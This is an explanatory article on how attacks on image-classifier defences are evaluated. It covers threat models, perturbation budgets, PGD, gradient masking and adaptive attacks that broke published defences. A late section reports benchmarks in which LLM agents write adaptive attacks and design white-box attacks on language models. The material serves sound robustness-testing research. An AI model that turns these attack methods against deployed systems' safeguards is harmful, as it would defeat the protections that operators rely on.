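# Threat models for evaluating adversarial defences: what attackers may know and how far they may change an input

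## Threat models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. Most research concerns image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. A defence is any change to the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to make adversarial examples rarer. To test a defence, researchers need a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. They also need a numerical measure of how well the classifier resists that attacker.

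The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees the same panda in both pictures. The noise changed each pixel value by only 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. For each value, the researchers calculated whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error, then moved the value in the direction that raised it.

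Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by εmn. For the same ε, this effect grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so changing each by 0.007 moves the total by 840m. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same effect to appear in them.

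### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the usual three parts. The US standards agency NIST uses the same three in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. For an image of a panda, an untargeted attack succeeds with any other label, while a targeted attack might require "gibbon". In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

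Attackers range from the white-box attacker, who knows the model, its weights and the defence, to the black-box attacker, who cannot see the weights and learns about the model only from its outputs or from similar models. The panda attack was white-box because it needed the network's internal calculations. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the probability of every class, those who see only the final label, and those who build a substitute model from the training data and hope that its adversarial examples also fool the target model.

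Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually choose a measure of distance between two pictures and set a maximum distance, the perturbation budget ε. A common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. These limits rule out an attacker who flips bits in the model's stored weights or replaces the original image with a different photograph. They make little sense for malware, because the attacker can change the program by any amount as long as it still does harm.

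Threat models that allow only small perturbations also fit some real attackers badly. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Such edits can change many pixels by far more than a small ε permits, so a good score against small perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to these attackers.

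### Why a claim needs stated limits

Carlini and colleagues argue that, without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible experiment could contradict it, or trivially false. Suppose a developer claims only that a classifier is "robust to adversarial examples". If the claim covers every possible alteration, a critic can refute it without looking at the model, by painting the panda photograph a uniform grey. If the developer may dismiss each successful attack by saying that the change was too large or that the attacker knew too much, no experiment can count against the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defence itself.

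Some published robustness results are trivially false. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, any limit over 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. The evaluation used only a weak one-step attack, which did not find this solution.

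An attack refutes a defence's robustness claim only if it stays within the limits stated in that claim. If a defence claims to withstand changes with a Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of at most 1.5, an attacker who breaks it with changes that are small in the ℓ∞ norm but exceed the ℓ2 limit has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim.

The sensible limits depend on the reason for testing, and Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons. The most obvious is security, where somebody stands to gain from the model's error. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to try to claim unemployment benefits. When testing for security, the threat model should describe a plausible attacker. For a spam filter whose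 weights never leave the company's servers, that may be someone who can only send messages and see which ones get through.

A second motive is reliability, which matters even when nobody is trying to cause a failure. A system that fails once in a billion random situations will pass almost any random test, because even a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of meeting a failure. An attack searches for the failure directly. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance disturbances will not cause a failure either. When reliability is the goal, the permitted changes should cover whatever the environment might produce, and there is little reason to restrict the attacker's knowledge, since the attack is only a way of searching for failures. Testing a self-driving car's vision system fits this motive better than it fits security, because few people would gain from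 making such a car misread a sign.

Researchers also use adversarial examples to compare machines with people. Classifiers that outperform humans on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing after changes that barely affect human viewers. The natural limit for this comparison is to allow only changes that leave people's answers the same, whether or not real attackers would stay within it. All three purposes require an estimate of the worst case, so Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker who will take as long as the best attack requires.

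### Two measures of robustness

Once the limits are fixed, robustness becomes a quantity with a definition. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its true label, x′ for the altered input and D for the chosen distance. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. One standard measure is the expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

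This quantity is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss L that the model incurs on any altered version within distance ε of the original. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of inputs that a perfect attacker could make the model misclassify. The remainder is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at perturbation budget ε.

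The other standard measure fixes no budget and asks how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

This measure is the average distance from each input to the closest altered version that the model gets wrong. For a targeted attack, the altered version x′ must satisfy f(x′) = t, where t is the label that the attacker wants. Some researchers report the median instead of the average.

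If the nearest adversarial examples for three test images lie at distances 1, 3 and 8, an attacker with a perturbation budget of 2 can make the model misclassify one image, so robust accuracy is two thirds. With a budget of 4, it is one third. The average smallest perturbation that causes an error is 4 whatever the budget. Dong and colleagues similarly divide attack methods into those that maximise the loss within a fixed budget ε and those that look for the smallest change that works.

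Both numbers are hard to obtain because the "max" and "min" in the formulas require a search for every image. To estimate ordinary accuracy, a tester only has to run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand samples and count the correct answers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. If each value may move up or down by at most 8 whole steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with 3,780 digits, so testers search only a selection of them.

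### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The most common search method uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per pixel value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The panda attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε along the signs of those entries. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

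1. Start from a random image in which every pixel value lies within ε of its value in the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Wherever a value has now strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
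5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model mislabels the final image. If it does not, the tester may restart from another random point.

Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training images throughout learning and adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the expected worst-case loss.

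### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step gradient sign attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and the perturbation budget were the same each time, and only the quality of the search improved. All three figures under attack are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy as the formula defines it, because a better attack might find errors on more images, and an error found by one attack still counts even if another attack misses it.

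When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within ε, or the search may have missed those that exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the second case "obscurity". An obscure model and a robust one can get the same score. The risk measured with one particular attack is never higher than the true *adversarial risk*, another name for the expected worst-case loss, so the measurement can make a model look safer than it is.

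Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the altered image's distance from the original and running it through the model. If a defence claims a robust accuracy of at least 60%, adversarial examples for more than 40% of the test images refute it, whichever method produced them. No number of failed attacks can prove the claim, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal". They recommend running several different attacks on each image and counting the image as safe only if all of them fail. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may still be lower.

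Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think such a bound was close to the truth. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, although, as they acknowledge, it cannot exclude isolated points with a much higher loss. It carries over poorly to a defence that gives the attacker useless gradients, since PGD then fails whether or not adversarial examples exist. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them.

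A verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to an image can alter its label. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the whole range from ε below it to ε above it, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for "panda" exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the label is proven safe. The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so a failed proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. The share of images with a completed proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Exact verification would give the true value, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete and that hard cases often can't be solved with any reasonable amount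 of computation.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between the share of test images proved safe and the share that survive attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network specifically to make proofs easier. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the verifier proved 35.84% of the test images safe, and 36.69% survived AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The network's robust accuracy on those images is therefore known to within one percentage point.

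The same researchers also tested an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Its accuracy under attack was higher, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not complete a proof for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they put the network's proved accuracy at about zero. The attack results suggest that it may well be the more robust of the two, but its true accuracy under attack could lie almost anywhere between zero and 41.99%. The provable network's guarantees come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 53.69% against 73.55%.

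Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness proofs typically establish only that no adversarial example exists within ε of each image on a particular list. The 35.84% figure applies only to CIFAR-10 test images at one distance and one budget, and a new photograph would need its own proof.

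## What a white-box attacker knows

Researchers claim that many defences withstand a "white-box" attacker. They agree that this attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, but disagree about what else the attacker knows. Their names for less informed attackers vary even more.

### The parts a defender can reveal or withhold

A classifier's architecture is the design of its layers and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker with both can run the model privately and calculate gradients for any image.

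An attacker who lacks the weights but has the training data and algorithm can still train a substitute model. Adversarial examples for the substitute often fool the original too, a property called transferability. An attacker who can only query the real model learns more if it returns scores for every class than if it returns only a label, because the scores show whether a tiny change has raised the wrong label's score, while a label gives information only when it changes.

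Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort what an attacker may know into four categories: model, data, training and defence. The table follows their scheme.

| Category | Component | More revealing | Less revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture | The exact design | A list of designs that includes the right one |
| Model | Weights | Every value | None |
| Model | Queries | Unlimited | A fixed number |
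| Model | Output | A score for every class | The winning label |
| Data | Training data | The training images | Other images from the same source, or unrelated images |
| Training | Training algorithm | The full procedure and its settings | Single facts, such as the loss function |
| Defence | Defence | The method and its parameters | The method alone, or a list of candidate methods |

Authors often don't state some of these assumptions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum examined recent attacks on image classifiers and found that most of the transfer attacks trained their substitute models with the defender's training procedure. The attacks depended on this access, but the papers did not list it among their assumptions about the attacker.

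### Conflicting uses of white, grey and black

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices while classifying an image, the attacker knows how likely each choice is but not which one will come up. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds the training data, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also adds the test data. These differences rarely change a result, because an attacker who can calculate gradients from the weights has little use for the training images.

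The differences between definitions of "grey-box" matter much more. In *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a detector of adversarial examples, the grey-box attacker knows the unprotected model completely but is unaware of the defence. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of such detectors, the grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the architecture, and has to train a substitute model. The survey of physical attacks uses the term for any attack that relies on transferability. A defence could pass one of these tests and fail another, so "robust to grey-box attacks" means very little without the definition.

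According to *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2018), "black-box" has at least three meanings. Some researchers use it for an attacker who can only send queries. Others use it for an attacker who trains substitute models and therefore knows a lot about how the defender built the target. A third group uses it for attacks that ignore the defence, whatever else the attacker knows.

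### Ranking attackers by what they know

Fenaux and Kerschbaum replace the colours with a mathematical ordering. They treat each kind of access as an oracle, a device that takes an input x and returns some information. In the simplest case, oracle O₁ dominates oracle O₂ if an efficient algorithm f can turn any answer from the first into the corresponding answer from the second:

$$O_2 \sqsubset O_1 \quad\text{if}\quad f\big(O_1(x)\big)=O_2(x)\ \text{ for every input } x$$

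Access to the weights is stronger than access to scores, because the attacker can run the model to get the scores. Access to scores is stronger than access to labels, because the label is just the class with the highest score, and the attacker can't recover the scores from it. Some kinds of access can't be ranked against each other. For example, an attacker can't derive the model's scores from the architecture without the weights, or the architecture from a list of scores.

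The result is a partial order, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw as a separate diagram for each of the four categories. An attacker with the weights but no data ranks higher in one category and lower in another than an attacker with the training set but no weights. Ge and colleagues make a similar observation and add that knowing every detail of the model is strictly more powerful for finding adversarial examples than knowing how it was made. The formal ordering records what each attacker has but does not measure how useful each item is.

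Even so, it exposes differences that the usual labels hide. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks against several attacks that they called black-box. In one, the attacker trained a separate copy of the network with the same defence. In another, the attacker trained a network with the same architecture, but only on unaltered images. In a third, the attacker used a substitute with a different architecture. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's tables, these are three different attackers. The first two differ only in whether they know about the defence, while the third knows about the defence but has only a list of possible architectures.

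Ge and colleagues call an attacker "translucent-box" if they know the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the weights. Published research usually contains all of these known details, so a reader of a defence paper is often in this position. The attacker repeats the training process to produce surrogate models, then attacks those.

The usual test of such an attacker is rather weak. Researchers train m models, make n adversarial examples on each, and try every example on the other m − 1 models. Five models with 100 examples each give 2,000 trials. The success rate describes an attacker who trains one surrogate and uses its examples without checking them on other models. Ge and colleagues propose a more thorough attacker, who trains many surrogates and looks for images that fool several of them at once. This attacker then tests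 each image on surrogates held back for the purpose and keeps only those that fool a chosen share of them. In their experiments, significantly more of the remaining images fooled the target. The usual test can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the tester has stated the attacker's knowledge correctly.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is short, few people need to see it, and its owner can replace it in minutes. Many people know a cipher's design, and replacing it after a leak may take years.

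The same reasoning applies to defences against adversarial examples. Engineers who leave a company know how its classifier works, and many defences are described in public papers. If a defence works only while attackers don't know about it, its owner has no quick remedy once they find out. Carlini and colleagues, in their guide to testing defences, conclude that it is unreasonable to assume the defence algorithm can be kept secret, even in black-box threat models. Ge and colleagues likewise see limited value in attacks that ignore the defence.

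Kerckhoffs's principle supports giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but giving them the weights as well needs further arguments. Ge and colleagues regard their translucent-box tests as consistent with the principle, and a defender might argue that the weights are a kind of key. But weights would make a poor key, since they fill large files, every installed copy of the model contains them, and replacing them requires retraining. Small secrets that a defender can change easily are easier to justify as keys.

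### The objection that attackers rarely have the weights

Most companies do not publish the weights of their commercial classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, therefore describes black-box attacks as more practical. *DAFAR* concentrates on attackers who do not know that its detector exists, on the grounds that confidentiality and product packaging make full information hard to get. This reasoning is odd because the attacker in this threat model still has the complete unprotected model, and packaging that can hide a detector can presumably hide the model's weights too.

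One reply to the objection is that weights leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its language model LLaMA and began offering the weights to approved researchers, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Anyone willing to take the software apart can also get the weights of a model that runs on a customer's phone or camera.

Attackers also may not need the weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled published results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the most successful transfer attack, the attackers had the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures. Undefended classifiers mislabelled 93.5% of the altered images on average, compared with about 25% of unaltered images. An attack that used only the classifiers' top labels caused errors on 99.5%. The attacks used different distance measures and limits,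 so we cannot rank them by these figures, but keeping the weights private gave these undefended models little protection.

The evidence is weaker for models with a defence. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest that transfer attacks on defended CIFAR-10 networks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, but the two kinds of attack were tested on different networks. Four of the five networks in the transfer experiments were trained on adversarial examples made on other models, and their error rates under attack ranged from 41% to 52%. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and its error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%. When Athalye and colleagues used the weights of a network with this defence to attack it, its error rate reached 53%. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that withholding an adversarially trained network's weights makes it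 harder to attack.

A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every attacker who knows less, but one that withstands a black-box attacker may still fail against a better informed one. A good white-box test therefore gives a cautious estimate of robustness that still applies if the weights leak or someone invents a better transfer attack. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* makes the related point that anyone designing a defence has to consider the strongest adversary.

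The objection still applies when someone wants to know the present risk to a particular system. If a private classifier blocks an account after fifty queries, its white-box error rate may be far higher than any outsider could cause. The owner can reasonably test it against an attacker with fifty queries and no access to the weights, and report the result as a claim about that attacker. Athalye and colleagues accepted claims of this kind, and left one defence out of their white-box survey because its developers had claimed only black-box security.

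### Oblivious, standard and adaptive attacks

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence is in place. Researchers usually simulate one by making adversarial examples for the unprotected model and feeding them to the defended system. MagNet, an early defence, was tested only against such attackers. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. If the reconstruction differs too much from the image, MagNet rejects the image as adversarial. Otherwise it passes a reconstruction to the classifier.

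An attacker who knows about MagNet can treat the autoencoders and the classifier as one large network and calculate gradients through all of it. Ge and colleagues describe a later attack that succeeded by searching for images that both fooled the classifier and escaped the detectors. Another defence, region-based classification, classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. It withstood a common attack that stops as soon as the wrong label is slightly ahead, but failed when attackers continued until the lead was slightly larger.

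In a standard white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defended system and runs an existing method, such as PGD, on all of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it. "White-box" describes what the attacker knows and "adaptive" describes how the attacker uses that knowledge, although *DAFAR* treats the two terms as synonyms.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear case of the difference. Roth and colleagues built a detector on the assumption that adversarial examples are fragile. It adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255.

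Standard attacks leave two kinds of trace that such a detector can find. PGD keeps raising the loss, so it produces images that the model mislabels with abnormally high confidence, and adding noise sharply lowers that confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just beyond the boundary between two classes, where a little noise often flips the label back.

Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture from another class, recorded the model's scores for it, and used PGD to alter the target image until its scores matched. The classifier mislabelled every altered image with ordinary confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the researchers also averaged over the random noise during the search, the detector caught none. They needed no more information than a standard white-box attacker has, and they used the same search method with a different goal.

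### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed white-box robustness for all nine on the basis of experiments; the study excluded defences with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to attackers but does not eliminate adversarial examples. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set.

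The useless gradients had three causes:

- **A step without a usable gradient.** Some defences process the image in a way that has no gradient or gives a wrong one. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, is an example. The attackers ran the real defence to get the model's answer, but replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a step returns almost the same image that it received, the approximation can simply be "no change".
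- **Random choices.** When a defence transforms each image at random, a gradient calculated for one draw may be wrong for the next. The attackers averaged gradients over many draws.
- **Very long calculations.** Some defences repeatedly feed an image through a network before classifying it. Over so many steps, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attackers rewrote the search so that it did not have to pass through the whole chain.

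Accuracy under these attacks was 0% for four of the six fully broken defences, and 5% and 9% for the other two. Three of the six were tested alone, although their developers had also proposed combining them with adversarial training. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In theory an attack could have reduced that to zero, but imperfections in the defence's components hindered the attack's search.

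The two defences without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the figure they had reported. A related method kept 15% at 0.015. The other developers had originally published better scores, but those came from attacks that didn't work.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check the quality of the newer tests, they selected thirteen defences from three major conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below its claimed level, and most of the defences added no robustness. They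 contacted the developers before publication, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new mathematical tools for this. They read each defence's source code, guessed which part mattered most, and tried the simplest attack on that part first. In the original tests, developers had often used an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had added so many terms to the attack's objective that the search could no longer optimise it.

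One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, used gradient masking on purpose. Each layer passes on only its k largest outputs, rather than all of its positive ones as in an ordinary network, and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version in which k was one tenth of the number of outputs in the layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the k largest, and the effect spreads through later layers. As the image changes, the loss stays almost level for a very short distance, jumps, and levels off again. The gradient describes the slope at a single point, so it contains no information about the next jump.

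The developers claimed 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with the new layers alone and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training, both against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and did not restart from other random points.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss did not rise reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss around individual images and saw plateaus, which suggested measuring the slope over a wider area.

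A staircase with steps 1 centimetre deep and 1 centimetre high shows why that helps. The surface is flat at almost every point, so the local slope there is zero. But two points 10 centimetres apart horizontally differ in height by 10 centimetres, so the average slope between them is one, which indicates which way is up.

At each step of the attack, the researchers sampled 20,000 random perturbations around the current image, with a typical size equal to the perturbation budget, and used them to estimate the average slope. They repeated this for 100 steps, which took about two million samples per image.

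| Network | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all alone | 13.1% | 0% |
| With adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row shows the more damaging result, because adversarial training normally gives real robustness and here the added defence removed it. Tramèr and colleagues observed the same problem in several other combinations. If masked gradients prevent the attack used during training from finding effective adversarial examples, the network learns little from that training.

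### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

An attacker who has the model's weights can run any black-box attack by ignoring the weights and using only the model's answers. The best white-box attack must therefore find at least as many adversarial examples as the best black-box one. Suppose a developer reports 60% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 35% under an attack that only sends queries. The robust accuracy is at most 35%, and something is wrong with the PGD attack. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of masked gradients.

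Two other warning signs follow from similar reasoning. One is that an attack taking many small steps does no better than one taking a single step. The other is that random sampling, even with 100,000 or more samples inside the permitted region, finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses. The sampling test can mislead when the defence is randomised. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one such classifier's accuracy on MNIST to below 50% with a few thousand random perturbations per image, then found that the classifier's own scores varied widely between runs. Some of the apparent successes came from that variation and had little to do with the perturbations.

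The comparison is useful only if the black-box attack is strong. The developers of k-winners-take-all ran black-box tests using adversarial examples from an independently trained copy, and called this the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if their training starts from different random weights, so an example that fools one may not fool the other. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can hardly refute the developers' claim of 50% robust accuracy.

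Attacks that query the defended model directly do not have this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even attacks using only the model's predicted label can match gradient-based attacks if they run until they stop improving. If such an attack does no better than PGD, that is some evidence against gradient masking, though both could still miss the same adversarial examples.

### AI agents that write adaptive attacks

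Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one had to be carefully adjusted to a particular defence. Software that reads a defence's code and writes its own attack might change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether agents based on large language models can do this.

The benchmark contains 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from 46 research papers, which the team narrowed down from more than 600,000 and whose code they could still run. The other 24 are known defences that were rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent may receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must alter the images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds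 if it cuts accuracy to less than half its normal level.

Because of this threshold, even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept just over half of its normal accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. A defence with real but modest robustness can therefore remain unbroken in the benchmark, however good the agent is.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages: getting the classifier running, making it possible to calculate gradients, trying a one-step attack, and extending that attack to many steps. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

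Many of the failures came from messy code and had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow. In other cases, agents followed masked gradients, which had also misled human researchers in 2018, and never found a remedy. Giving the model an existing paper on how to break the defence did not significantly improve the results, so a lack of information was probably not the models' main difficulty at that time.

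Performance on the course exercises was a poor guide to performance on research code. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises but nearly twice as many real defences as the older model. The attacks were cheap, at about $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

Scores rose within months. In July 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Agents have also begun to design their own attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they produced white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing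 methods for attacking language models.

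## What a defender may keep secret

If the attacker in a white-box test knows every future random choice or key, as well as the model and the defence, the test evaluates a weaker system than the one the developers proposed. For example, a defence might flip a coin before classifying each image to decide whether to process it in way A or way B. Suppose one small perturbation fools the classifier only after A, and another only after B. An attacker who can't predict the coin has to guess which perturbation to use and succeeds half the time, whereas knowing the result in advance would let the attacker succeed every time.

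The same holds for any random defence. Write t for the random choice, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_{\delta} L(t,\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t,\delta)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker picks a perturbation after seeing the random choice, while on the right the attacker must pick one before seeing it. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the coin example gives 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. In a fair test of a random defence, the attacker should therefore know the probabilities but not the draws, and in a fair test of a keyed defence, the algorithm but not the key. Developers could abuse this allowance by declaring anything inconvenient a secret, so the field needs criteria for what may count as one.

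### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and non-extractable. A secret is easy to replace if an efficient procedure can generate a new one after a leak, and non-extractable if an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet both conditions, because the system uses each draw only once and earlier draws don't help an attacker predict later ones.

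Carlini and colleagues also describe a secret that fails, a single random vector that is fixed once and added to the network's output for every image. For example, if the secret vector for a three-class classifier is (0.3, −0.8, 1.1) and the network's own scores for an image are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), the system returns (2.3, 0.2, 1.6). A white-box attacker can calculate the network's scores privately, subtract them from the returned scores and recover the whole vector with one query. The defender can easily draw a new vector, but the attacker can recover that one with one more query.

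Returning only the label slows the attacker down but doesn't protect the secret. If an image with private scores (1.4, 0.2, 0.5) gets the first label, the secret vector's third entry exceeds its first by less than 0.9. If another image with private scores (1.2, 0.2, 0.5) gets the third label, the difference is more than 0.7. After two queries, the attacker knows that the difference, which is actually 0.8, lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

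### Attacks must stay within the claim

Attackers, in turn, must stay within the threat model that the developers stated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a claim limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. Their example of an attack outside that claim changes each pixel value by less than 0.1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, nearly four times the limit. Changing every value by 0.027 would stay just within it.

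The larger attack does not refute the claim, but it suggests that the system may be of limited use in practice, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within the ℓ2 limit.

The rule covers what an attacker knows as well as how far they change an input. Someone who copies a key from the defender's server and then fools the classifier has shown what a leak would allow, but has not refuted a claim about attackers without the key. Image quilting is a subtler case. This defence rebuilds each picture from small patches of unaltered pictures, making some choices at random. Its developers had called the attacker's lack of access to those choices "particularly crucial", but Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% without knowing them in advance. After corresponding with the developers, Athalye and colleagues added that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete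 information about the quilting process, a narrower claim that their attack does not test.

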